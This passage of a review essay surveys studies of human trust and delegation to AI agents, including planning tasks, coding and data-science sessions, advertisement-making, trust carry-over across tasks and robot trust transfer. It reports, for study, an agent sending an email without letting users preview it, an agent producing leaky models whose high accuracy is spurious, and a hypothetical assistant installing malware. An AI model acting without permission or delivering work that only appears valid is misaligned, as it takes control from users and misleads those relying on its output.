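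This measure shows what people hand over as well as how much. A user who chooses the features of a website and leaves the code to the agent relies on it differently from one who asks it for a business idea. The number of actions per instruction partly reflects this division. The agent took about eight actions per instruction when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made over 80% of the planning decisions.

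However, a share of decisions is a rough measure of reliance, because it gives the choice of a programming language the same weight as the choice of which customers' data to use. It is also unclear who made a decision when the agent proposes three approaches and the user picks one, or when the user replies "sounds good" to a plan she has barely read.

Experts' instructions led the agent to take more than twice as many actions as novices' did, and to write about five times as much text (3,200 words compared with 600). Experts may have trusted the agent more, but they can also write better instructions, so the amount of work doesn't measure trust alone. An accountant who knows which rules a reconciliation script must follow can describe the whole job at once, while someone who doesn't know the rules has to find them out one question at a time.

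The difference may come partly from how expertise was rated. Anthropic had a language model judge users' expertise from the transcript, partly by how precisely they framed their directions. Precise directions may lead the agent to do more, regardless of the user's expertise. A user who gives detailed directions on a subject she has just looked up might therefore receive a high rating and also set off a long chain of actions.

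Experts' greater reliance may also be more appropriate. Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required evidence in the transcript, such as passing software tests or the user's confirmation that the work was right. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used the code or threw it away, so an error that passed the tests would go undetected.

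The length of the longest turns is another possible sign of trust. Anthropic found that the 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. However, turn length is a poor way to compare agents, because a faster model can do the same work in less time.

### Trusting a plan before the agent acts on it

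Usage logs rarely include what people thought of the agent at the time. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) recorded both behaviour and stated trust while 248 participants each used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card, setting an alarm and booking flights. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation, so no real money moved. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both, and some could only watch.

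The agent's plans were good for three of the tasks and flawed for the other three. After seeing each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to lead to a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a top-quality plan or distrusted a worse one. On average, participants' trust was calibrated for half the plans, the same score they would have got by trusting all six.

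In the groups that couldn't edit the plans, 81% to 97% of participants trusted each good plan, and 79% to 97% trusted each flawed one. Being able to edit the plan didn't improve calibration on any task. Like reader A, who followed right and wrong advice equally often, these participants hardly distinguished good plans from flawed ones.

But the scoring makes participants' judgement look worse than it was. He and colleagues asked about the outcome but scored the answers by the quality of the plan, and the two didn't always match. Working alone, the agent completed the credit-card task correctly 78% of the time from a flawed plan, yet anyone who trusted that plan counted as wrong. The plan for a trip to Japan was top quality, but the agent succeeded only 6% of the time because it kept choosing an unsuitable itinerary. Anyone who trusted that plan still counted as right. One plan also had an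 obscure flaw. It put two currency transactions in a single step, when the agent could perform only one action per step. A tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan would have looked fine to anyone who forgot it.

People often intervened even though they said they trusted the plans. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Of the 124 who could correct the agent's actions, 114 did so at least once, replacing its choice with their own 445 times in total. A researcher who counted only these interventions might conclude that people were suspicious of the agent, while one who looked only at stated trust would conclude that they were too trusting.

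The interventions did not reliably help. Editing improved the plan for the currency task, and the success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also edited good plans and made them worse on average. Correcting the AI's actions raised the success rate on the trip to Japan from about 5% to over 20%, since people could reject the unsuitable itinerary, but it made no clear difference to the success rate on most other tasks.

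Participants may have made some edits only because the screen had editing buttons. They also knew they were testing an assistant and earned a small bonus for each good plan and correct result, so they had reasons to look for improvements in plans they already trusted. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a 2022 model that made mistakes a current agent would be much less likely to make. The results are therefore more useful for showing how far stated trust and behaviour can differ than for estimating how often people miss a flaw today.

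### Checking the finished work

Mayer and colleagues scored monitoring as caution, but people also monitor agents because they like to know what is happening. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested a display of a coding agent's steps and found that some users cared mainly about the final outcome and trusted the agent with the rest. Others often looked through the steps to keep a stronger sense of control. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin oversight before the agent acts, while configuring it and planning the work. Someone who has limited what the agent can reach may have good reason to check less afterwards.

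Frequent activity doesn't show that a person is checking the AI's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom said they kept prompting and approving without thinking much about the content. A long exchange could consist mostly of "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". A short prompt could come from someone who wasn't paying attention or from someone who knew exactly what to ask for.

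Dissanayake and colleagues then gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that still passed the available checks, and sometimes visibly failed them. People readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the defects that passed the checks and felt very confident when they did. Either their own checks were too general to reveal the problem, or they found the evidence and misread it. A log would show that these people had reviewed the work, even though their review missed the defect.

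In a small study, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University looked at the same problem in a task closer to a real job. For *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use the same coding agent on the same data-science task. There were five each of data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers. The company had used the task as a take-home test for job applicants, who had several days and no AI. The participants had 30 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

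Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, and write it up in a notebook that combines code, results and explanation. As stated in the instructions, the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute label or simulate one. When the researchers gave the agent only the instructions, it created the label from the same information it then used for its predictions. This is like labelling every employee who works long hours as a leaver, then concluding that working hours predict leaving. The agent's model appeared to be about 90% accurate or better, but it had only recovered the rule the agent used to create the labels.

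This flaw appeared in 11 of the 20 notebooks, or 11 of the 15 that contained a trained model. None of the 11 people who submitted those notebooks noticed it, though the study classed four of them as experts. An agent's work can therefore be complete, run without errors and report a high score without answering a real question. A researcher who judged delegation by whether the work was finished would have rated some of these people's reliance on the agent as appropriate.

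Before the session, participants answered four questions about their trust in AI for data science and their comfort with delegating to it. Those who reported more trust were later more confident in their output (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with their use of AI (0.53), but their notebooks were not detectably more complete or valid.

Ma and colleagues call their findings hypothesis-generating. Their study had only 20 participants, all from one company. With a sample that small, a correlation has to be about 0.45 or higher to be statistically significant, so trust could have a moderate effect on quality that the study was too small to reliably detect. Participants with more trust also tended to have more data-science expertise (a correlation of 0.51), so some of their confidence may have come from knowing the subject.

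The study also compared what people said about delegation with what they did. Participants rated how involved they usually are when working with AI, on a five-point scale from no involvement, with everything left to the agent, to full involvement. Two researchers used the same scale to rate how involved each person was in their session. The two ratings were only weakly related. Seven of the 12 people with less expertise were less involved than they had said, and none was more involved. Of the eight experts, three were less involved than they had said and five were more involved.

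One designer described his approach as human-led but sent only two prompts in the session. He pasted in the instructions and asked for a plan, then asked whether the result met all the requirements. His notebook was complete, but afterwards he could not explain how the model worked.

His answer may still have honestly described his usual work, since participants rated how they normally use AI. A designer who leads the AI on a design may have little choice but to follow it in data science. Conversely, a data scientist who trusted AI highly said that he mostly read its summaries at work, but he worked through this task by hand because he didn't know the data. Neither man's behaviour shows that his trust had changed.

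Another designer, who reported the least trust, still let the agent do most of the work. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to," she said. Her behaviour would count as reliance in any log, but she relied on the agent because she lacked the skill to do the task herself.

People's actual involvement was more clearly related to the results than what they had said. The more involved they were, the less they finished (a correlation of −0.59) and the better they understood their work (0.73). The half-hour limit probably made this trade-off stronger, since someone who stopped to examine the data had less time left to build a model. With the several days that job applicants had, a careful person might have both finished the task and understood it.

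### Making advertisements with an agent

A much larger experiment, reported in Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), provides evidence on delegation. The researchers randomly assigned 2,234 Americans to work with either a person or an AI and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Partners shared a chat and a workspace, where both could write text, choose pictures and generate new ones. The AI, based on GPT-4o, could do everything a human partner could except submit an advertisement. Nobody told the participants what their partner was, but 94.5% of those with an AI guessed correctly.

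People with an AI partner directed the work more and left more of the writing to their partner than people in human pairs did. The AI did 58% of the text work on average, while each person in a human pair necessarily averaged 50%. People with an AI also made 73% fewer direct edits to the text but sent 56% more messages, and a larger share of those messages concerned the task rather than being social.

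Ju and Aral call the partner's share of the text "delegation", but participants may not have chosen to hand over all of it. The software prompted the AI every ten seconds to choose whether to act, so the AI could write a headline before anyone asked for one. It may also have written more just because it was faster. The researchers attributed text to the AI when more than ten characters appeared at once, so a sentence that a participant pasted in could count as the AI's. Someone who made few edits may have liked the text, or may have asked the AI in the chat to change it.

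One result comes closer to showing that trust leads to reliance. The AI's share of the writing was 6.6 percentage points higher in the minutes around a participant's praise for its work. Praise between human partners had no significant effect of this kind. Ju and Aral suggest that people discovered what the AI could do and then delegated more. Alternatively, people may have praised the AI because it was writing a lot at the time, or they may have typed less of the advertisement while they were typing compliments.

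People with AI partners each submitted 50% more advertisements than people with human partners, though a human pair still produced more in total because it had two people. Outside raters scored the human-AI pairs' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. Their advertisements were also more alike. Among people with AI partners, those who left more of the writing to the AI produced better text but fewer and less varied advertisements. They relied on the AI well if the standard is text quality, but too much if it is the number and variety of advertisements.

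Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social media platform X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. The two kinds of team did about equally well on click rate, cost per click and how long readers looked at the report. Advertisements with higher-rated text got slightly more clicks, about 3.5% more for each point on the raters' scale. This is a stronger test of the work than most creative experiments include, because the readers didn't know they were judging it. But it doesn't show whether each person delegated the right parts, or how much the AI added, because the experiment had no group of people working alone.

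Participants also risked little by letting this agent act, because it couldn't publish anything and they could see every change before they submitted an advertisement. Delegating text under these conditions is closer to keeping an AI's draft than to letting it email four thousand customers. In the final part of the study, the researchers gave the AI different personalities, and MIT Sloan's *4 new studies about agentic AI* reports that some combinations of human and AI personality produced better work than others. For example, conscientious people made better images with an AI designed to be open to new ideas. Those results concern the quality and quantity of the work, which can improve without the person trusting the AI more. Ju and Aral have founded a company that matches people with AI personalities, which gives them a commercial interest in the effect.

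## Does trust formed in one task carry over to the next?

After the marketing manager's AI picks a good supplier, she may expect it to write a good campaign. To test whether people reason this way, researchers have to follow the same person across tasks, and few have done so with language models. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) followed 240 American adults through three tasks with what looked like a single AI assistant. They asked participants how often they expected the assistant to be right, which covers only its ability and is therefore narrower than trust. They also recorded whether participants delegated to it.

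### One assistant, three tasks

Participants judged whether sentences were grammatically correct, planned a day's travel, and answered questions about pictures. Each of the three tasks had ten trials, for a total of 7,200 across all participants. The researchers wrote the assistant's answers in advance so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. They rotated the order of the tasks so that each came first, second and third equally often.

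Before each task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to be right and how confident they were in their own ability. On each trial they either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and gave both ratings again. Because they saw the assistant's answer even when they hadn't delegated, cautious people got as much evidence about the assistant as trusting people did. They could earn a bonus for good performance, so delegating to a bad assistant could cost them money.

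People carried part of their belief from one task into the next. If one person finished a task with a belief 10 points higher than another's, she started the next task about 3 points higher (a coefficient of 0.296). In a simpler statistical model, the coefficient was 0.43, or about 4 points.

Within each task, people learned from the assistant's results, but slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared them with someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. For this kind of task, the rule gives:

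change in belief = (result − current belief) / (strength of first belief + results seen so far, including this one)

The updating rule counts a right answer as 100 and a wrong one as 0, and it measures the strength of a person's initial belief by the number of observations that belief is worth. Someone who starts at 70 with a belief worth ten observations should move up by 30/11, or 2.7 points, after one right answer. The researchers estimated the strength of each person's belief by asking what they would think after one right answer and after one wrong one. On average, people moved 52% as far as the rule required.

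The true shortfall may be smaller. People's answers to hypothetical questions are imprecise, and random error in a benchmark based on those answers makes behaviour look less responsive to the benchmark than it really is. The 52% also comes from fewer than half of the trials, because many people's hypothetical answers failed the researchers' quality checks. Looser checks and substitute values gave similar results, 47% to 49%, but they don't make the answers more precise.

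When Biswas and colleagues analysed belief in the assistant and self-confidence together, belief that was 10 points higher went with 21% higher odds of delegating, while self-confidence that was 10 points higher went with 14% lower odds. Among people with the same belief about the assistant, the odds of delegating were more than twice as high for travel planning as for grammar, and more than three times as high for pictures as for grammar. Perhaps people were surer of their own grammar, or found it easier to judge a sentence than to plan a day out.

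### What a head start is worth

In a hypothetical case, two users finish a task with the same assistant, one believing it is right 90% of the time and the other 50%. With a coefficient of 0.296, their 40-point gap would shrink to about 12 points at the start of the next task.

Suppose each user's starting belief carries as much weight as ten observations, and both users now watch the assistant complete the same ten trials. If they follow Bayes' rule, they give their starting beliefs and the new evidence equal weight, so the 12-point gap between them halves to 6. If they move only half as far as the rule requires, the gap shrinks to 9 points, three quarters of its original size.

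The effect on delegation is smaller. If the more sceptical of two users delegates half of the time, a user whose belief is 12 points higher would delegate about 56% of the time, and one whose belief is 9 points higher would delegate about 54%. Over ten trials, the difference is roughly half a decision. Even this estimate assumes that changing a person's belief would change their delegation as much as the comparison between people suggests. Biswas and colleagues measured carry-over in people's stated expectations, then linked delegation to the belief stated just before each trial. They did not report whether a good experience in one task led directly to more delegation in the next.

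### Optimists and their expectations

Some people are more optimistic about AI than others. An optimist will tend to give high ratings at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if her experience of the first task had no effect on the second rating. In this study, people who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of readiness to trust automation expected the assistant to be about 8 points more accurate before they had seen it do the task. The carry-over remained when Biswas and colleagues adjusted for AI literacy and for how much people enjoy thinking, but they did not adjust for readiness to trust automation.

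Comparing each person only with herself removes the effect of stable optimism. In the paper's appendix, this analysis gives a smaller coefficient of 0.041, which is no longer distinguishable from zero. But the method probably underestimates carry-over, because it has only two observations per person and they are not independent. Someone who happens to give a very high rating at the start of her second task is also likely to finish that task with a high rating. If she then starts the third task at her usual level, her expectation has fallen just after her belief rose, which counts as evidence against carry-over.

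The random order of the tasks provides a better test because people's personalities couldn't affect which task came first. For each extra point of accuracy the assistant achieved in the previous task, people's initial expectations for the next task were 0.088 points higher. Someone who had just seen the assistant get 90% right therefore expected about 5 points more from it than someone who had just seen it get 30% right. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and optimism can't explain it.

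Converting those 5 points into a rate of carry-over is harder. People learned slowly, so their beliefs after the two tasks were presumably much less than 60 points apart. If the gap was 30 points, for example, people would have carried over about 18% of it, well below the main estimate of 30%.

Each accuracy level was also always paired with the same task, so the 5-point difference between people who had just done the picture task and those who had just done the grammar task could come from the AI's accuracy or from the tasks themselves. The AI's 30% accuracy on the grammar task was worse than chance for a yes-or-no judgement. Someone used to language models that write fluent prose might have concluded that this one was broken and expected little from it afterwards. The effect might be smaller after a less unusual failure.

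### Is it a mistake to carry trust over?

Biswas and colleagues consider it rational to reset trust completely when the task changes, so they count any carry-over as a bias. They argue that an AI's accuracy varies from task to task, and that skill at grammar is not evidence of skill at travel planning. People who carry over their expectations may rely on an assistant for a task it does poorly because they saw it do a different task well.

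But the same assistant did all three tasks, and its skills may be related. A more capable model is often better at both writing and planning. Suppose the manager thinks that AI assistants' accuracy varies equally widely on two tasks, with a correlation of 0.3 between them. If experience raises her estimate for the first task by 10 points, she should raise her estimate for the second by 3. Biswas and colleagues found almost exactly this. A full reset would be right only if she thought the two skills were unrelated.

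The participants also had little other information on which to base their expectations. Given the same previous belief, they expected about the same accuracy on grammar, travel and pictures, so they apparently had no strong idea which task would suit the assistant. People do distinguish between tasks when they know a system better. For instance, students in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) trusted ChatGPT to summarise and write code but not to cite references.

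Carrying expectations over misled people in this experiment, but only because of how the researchers had set the accuracies. Each participant met each level of accuracy once, so the task after the 90% one had to be at one of the other two levels, which averaged 45%. After the 30% task, the remaining levels averaged 75%. A participant who knew this should have lowered her expectations after a good run, by 5 points for every extra 10 points of accuracy. Assistants outside the laboratory don't work like that, and the participants had no reason to suspect that this one did. Whether carry-over misleads people in ordinary use depends on how closely a real assistant's skills are related, which this study wasn't designed to measure.

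Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, had earlier built a model of trust in which a rational person carries evidence over from one task to another, and carries more of it when the tasks are similar. The model places tasks on a mental map. In simplified form, the similarity of two tasks is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them on the map. Similarity is 1 for identical tasks, 0.37 at a distance of 1, and 0.02 at a distance of 2. When a person sees a robot succeed at one task, her underlying confidence in it for another task rises in proportion to the similarity of the two tasks. In this model, a complete reset happens when two tasks are very far apart.

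Soh and colleagues found that models of this type predicted people's trust in robots on new tasks better than older models, which represent trust as a single number. This is evidence that people carry what they learn about a robot from one task to another in an orderly way. They may still carry over too much or too little, because the models' map of tasks reflects which tasks seem similar to people, and tasks that seem similar may require quite different abilities from a machine.

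### Similar tasks, easier tasks

The model is based on an experiment in which 32 people watched a robot pick up objects and move around a mock apartment, and rode in a simulated self-driving car that parked and dealt with traffic. In each setting, they saw the machine succeed twice or fail twice at one kind of task. Before and after seeing this, they rated how much they trusted the machine to do other tasks, using a seven-point scale.

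Participants' trust changed most for tasks like the ones they had seen. After they watched the household robot, their trust in it for another task of the same kind differed from their trust for the task they had watched by only 0.28 points, compared with 1.78 points for a task of a different kind. One participant trusted the robot with a can of crisps because the can was shaped like the bottle it had just picked up. Trust also changed a little for tasks of a different kind, so participants hadn't treated them as wholly unrelated.

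The effect of seeing the car succeed also seemed to carry over better to easier tasks than to harder ones. Among people who had seen it succeed, trust for the task they had watched differed from trust for an easier task by 1.25 points and from trust for a harder one by 2.43 points. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because anyone would trust a car less at a busy roundabout than at an empty one, whatever they had just seen. The results also suggested that the effect of seeing a failure carries over more readily to harder tasks, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

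A general questionnaire about trust in the robot missed much of this variation. Its scores correlated at over 0.9 with people's trust for tasks like the ones they had watched, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 for tasks of a different kind. Participants rated the robots but never had to depend on them, so the experiment shows carry-over only in stated trust.

In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) added a decision with points at stake. They recruited 400 people for an online drone game and told half of them that another player was controlling the drone. Participants first watched the drone search for targets in five scenarios. They could let it choose where to fly, or give up points to take over. They then made the same choice for mapping and firefighting, without seeing how those missions turned out.

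The researchers picked these tasks to separate what people might learn about the drone's skill from what they might learn about its tendency to take risks. Mapping needed the same skill as searching, taking photographs in bad weather, but involved no choice between a safe and a risky location. Firefighting involved that choice but needed a new skill. Among people who knew they were playing with a robot, ratings of the drone's skill changed less from searching to mapping than from searching to firefighting (0.14 against 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1). Ratings of its tendency to take risks changed less from searching to firefighting than from searching to mapping (0.16 against 0.22). People seem to have carried each impression to the task where it was relevant, though the differences are small.

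People also delegated more when they thought the drone was skilled and when they thought its appetite for risk matched their own. A model that included these impressions alongside stated trust predicted their choices clearly better than stated trust alone. So the manager could be impressed by her AI's skill and still not let it send the mailing if she thinks it would take more risk than she would. People also reported more trust in the supposed human player, but they did not delegate to him detectably more often.

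Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2024), in *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments*, found much less carry-over. In their first study, 26 people in virtual reality spent three minutes on a spaceship with a robot that repaired damaged tubes. They then moved to a warehouse, rated the same robot on ten new tasks and decided which ones to assign to it, believing they would have to do the rest themselves. Another 25 people went straight to the warehouse. On average, the two groups trusted the robot about equally and assigned it about as many tasks. The one clear exception was fixing broken equipment, for which the spaceship group trusted it more. That group had seen its welding tool, which was hidden when the robot stood still.

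A second study added 29 people who had seen the robot make mistakes on the spaceship, and they trusted it no less in the warehouse. But the mistakes were mild and happened only in the practice session, when the robot misheard an instruction, failed to recognise a damaged tube, got its welder stuck for a few seconds and announced a repair it had already finished. It then worked properly for the whole mission. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the studies could reliably detect only a large difference, so they don't rule out carry-over of the size Biswas and colleagues found.

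Law and colleagues concluded from a third study that carry-over depends on the person. When a new task was more similar to one they had watched the robot do, 12 of the 52 people trusted the robot more and 23 trusted it less. For the other 17, trust was unrelated to similarity. Each person's result came from only four pairs of tasks, so a pattern could easily have appeared by chance. People may well differ in how much their trust carries over, but showing this would take many more tasks per person.

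### From one AI to another

People may also apply what they learn about one system to another. In *Investigating Cross-Agent Trust Transfer* (Hei, Gioumatzidou and colleagues, 2026), people made drawings with two robots, one that gave advice and a robotic arm that carried it out. Accurate advice raised trust in both robots, but inaccurate advice did not lower trust in the arm. The arm's reliability had no significant effect on how often people followed the other robot's advice. Although the participants were drawing, the advice could be right or wrong, so this is closer to a decision task than to open-ended creative work.

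Other research suggests that blame does spread. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) used a survey experiment to test whether seeing one algorithm perform badly makes people less willing to use unrelated ones. According to Biswas and colleagues, it does, apparently because people lose faith in what humans and AI can achieve together. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 people, on mistakes in public services such as the allocation of benefits. People generalised an AI's failure to other AI systems more than a human's failure to other humans.

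The same may be true of wrongdoing. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), people read about an assistant who deliberately installs malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind, disrupting everyone else's work. In the first experiment, readers came to think worse of chatbot assistants in general if the culprit was a chatbot, and of human assistants in general if it was a person. Ratings of how likely the group was to act immorally, on a seven-point scale, rose by 1.19 points for chatbots and 0.82 for human assistants, a difference that was not statistically significant.

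In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and readers rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". This time the AI's behaviour damaged the reputation of all AIs, but the human's behaviour did not damage the reputation of all humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans, as they often do with members of groups they don't belong to.

They call this a double standard, but it isn't obviously unfair. Many AI products run on the same few models, so a fault in one is some evidence about others, whereas one office worker's dishonesty is almost no evidence about other people. The inference becomes doubtful when the AI systems have little in common. Participants in these experiments also never had to decide whether to use an AI. Someone who has read about Ezal may think worse of AIs and still ask one to check her spelling, since nothing in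 the story suggests that AIs are bad at checking spelling.

### When an AI fails at something easy

In a study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), Raux and Dreyfuss found that people judge how hard a task is for an AI by how hard it is for humans. As a result, they read too much into an AI's failures on tasks humans find easy and its successes on tasks humans find hard. Most people would not ask a colleague who can't add up a column of figures to audit the accounts, but the same reasoning can mislead them about an AI, which may fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. They may then turn down a useful system because of a failure that is a poor guide to the rest of its work.

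*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* tested whether seeing an AI tool make errors changes people's behaviour. Its 577 participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

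If the tool were to work as well for the participants as it had in the demonstration, a bidder who cared only about average earnings should have bid its success rate times 50 cents:

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Success rate × 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People relied less on the tool after more failures, but their bids fell by only 6 cents, compared with the 20 cents the calculation gives. This small drop resembles the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues found. It could also reflect dislike of risk, or participants' doubts that the instructions they had to write themselves would succeed where the demonstration had.

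The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. The experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 4 cents, which wouldn't be trivial next to the 6-cent effect of seeing four more failures. Failures on easy diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of how useful AI would be to them slightly more than failures on hard ones did, though the evidence was borderline.

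Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman got a different result in four experiments on "blatant" mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognise. People were less likely to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make such mistakes. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because an easy task is different from an obvious mistake. The diagram experiment showed participants the intended diagram beside the tool's attempt, so they could spot a failure on a complex diagram as well as on a simple one. The simplest diagrams had three boxes and the most complex had seven. Most adults could draw either, so participants may not have found a failure at three boxes much stranger than a failure at seven.

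## When would trust from decisions reach creative and agentic work?

No published experiment appears to have built people's trust in an AI on decision tasks and then measured how much they relied on it for creative or agentic work. So we don't know how much the marketing manager's good experience with a supplier affects the share of the AI's campaign she keeps, or whether she reads the emails before they go out.

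A few experiments come close to testing whether trust carries over from decision tasks to creative ones. Biswas and colleagues found that people carried part of their belief in an assistant from one task to the next, but all three of their tasks had right answers. Welzel and Vincent covered both analytical and creative writing, but each person had the AI's help with only one of the two, so they could not compare the same person's reliance across both.

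In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, people said they became more willing to take the model's advice over five days, and then saw its ideas for using a paperclip. But advice about relationships can't be marked right or wrong, and the researchers varied what information the model had about each person, not how well it performed.

### Do people trust AI less with creative work?

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective than for tasks that seemed objective. The research included four online experiments with over 1,400 people and two field studies with over 56,000. People believed algorithms lacked the abilities subjective tasks require. Making a task seem more objective made people more willing to use an algorithm for it.

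Some subjective tasks aren't creative. Choosing whom to date, for example, depends on taste but doesn't produce a text or a design. The work also came out three years before ChatGPT, when few people had seen an AI write a passable story.

In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) predicted the opposite, that people would trust generative AI more than AI that makes recommendations, partly because of the excitement around it. They preregistered this prediction (put it on record before running the experiment). They then asked 280 Italians to imagine using six AI systems, one generative and one that made recommendations in each of medicine, insurance and personal relationships.

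On average, people trusted the recommendation systems more than the generative ones. The gap was clear in relationships and insurance but undetectable in medicine. In insurance, people trusted the generative system less but were about as willing to follow it. A generative system for insurance is very different from one that writes ghost stories, so the experiment is better evidence of how people react to the two labels than of trust in creative work.

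Some participants first read about the history or abilities of AI, while others read a recipe for tiramisu. Which text they read made no detectable difference to their trust. Watching an AI succeed may be more persuasive than reading about one, but participants in this experiment never saw an AI perform a task.

People who do see an AI's work may trust it about equally across tasks. In *The Task Matters*, Liang, Crowston and You had 236 people each do one of four tasks, then showed them ChatGPT's answer. Average trust out of 7 was 5.28 for continuing a number series, 5.19 for thinking of unusual uses for an object, 5.09 for planning a city trip and 5.40 for a decision about surviving on an island. These gaps are small, since ratings within each group typically varied by about a point. However, each person saw only one answer, and the researchers had picked tasks that ChatGPT did well.

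Liang and colleagues also found that people trusted ChatGPT more when its approach seemed similar to their own, in the creative task as well as in the trip and survival tasks. They had expected similarity not to matter for creative ideas, since a partner who thinks differently can be more useful. They found no clear link for the number series, the only one of the four tasks with a single correct answer, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that this task differed from the others. If it did, a long run of correct answers might convince the manager that her AI is accurate without giving her any reason to think it shares her taste.

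Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI agent to do, from none (0) to all of it (4). Each person rated one scenario from each of nine areas of life. Creative work averaged 1.93, about the same as medicine (1.95) and professional work (1.96). Travel averaged 2.40 and mental health 1.51. People were fairly reluctant to hand over creative work, but no more than some kinds of work in which mistakes are easier to define.

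### Better results don't mean more trust

Two well-known comparisons of creative tasks with other tasks measured how well people performed with AI. One of them, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On a set of product-development tasks that included creative work, graders rated the work of consultants with AI about 40% higher than that of consultants without it. On a business problem with a correct answer, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right.

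The researchers chose the business problem because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, so the experiment compared work the model did well with work it did badly. The same model might have failed at a harder creative task. Each consultant did only one of the two kinds of work, so the experiment can't show whether success at one would have made anyone careless at the other. Boston Consulting Group concluded in its own report that people trusted the AI too little where it helped and too much where it didn't. But a wrong answer doesn't prove that a consultant trusted the AI too much, because the consultant may have checked the answer and missed the mistake.

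Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments to compare people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse. It did worse in decision tasks and better in tasks that involved creating something, though the gain was small enough to be chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but only about a tenth of the results came from creation tasks.

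This meta-analysis measured performance, not trust, and one can't be inferred from the other. In a decision task, someone who copies every answer from an AI will score as well as the AI, so a team that does worse must have overruled some of the AI's correct answers. In a creative task, though, a good result could come from a writer who kept the AI's whole draft or from one who discarded most of it.

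Later results don't all fit the pattern. In the trivia tournament, a decision task, teams did better than either of their AI advisers. The creative experiments, in Venice and in advertising, compared people who had an AI with people who didn't, so they don't show whether people with an AI did better than the AI alone would have.

### The agent that sent the email

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, where it can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use it for five everyday tasks. All of the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent like this one. After each task they rated it on several five-point scales:

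| Task, in the order students did it | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

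Students trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with the deadline, the internships or the assignment, and they wanted the agent to ask first far more than in any other task.

OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to the students. All 20 raised this when the researchers asked what had been most confusing or risky about the task, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. One thought it was risky to let the agent send the message unchecked but added that "it did a good job with the information provided." Another had told the agent to send the email once it was written but still thought it should have stopped for a person to review it.

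Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for when a person accepts that the agent did the work competently but wishes it hadn't acted without permission. It also came up in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder, though they had no complaint about the schedule in it.

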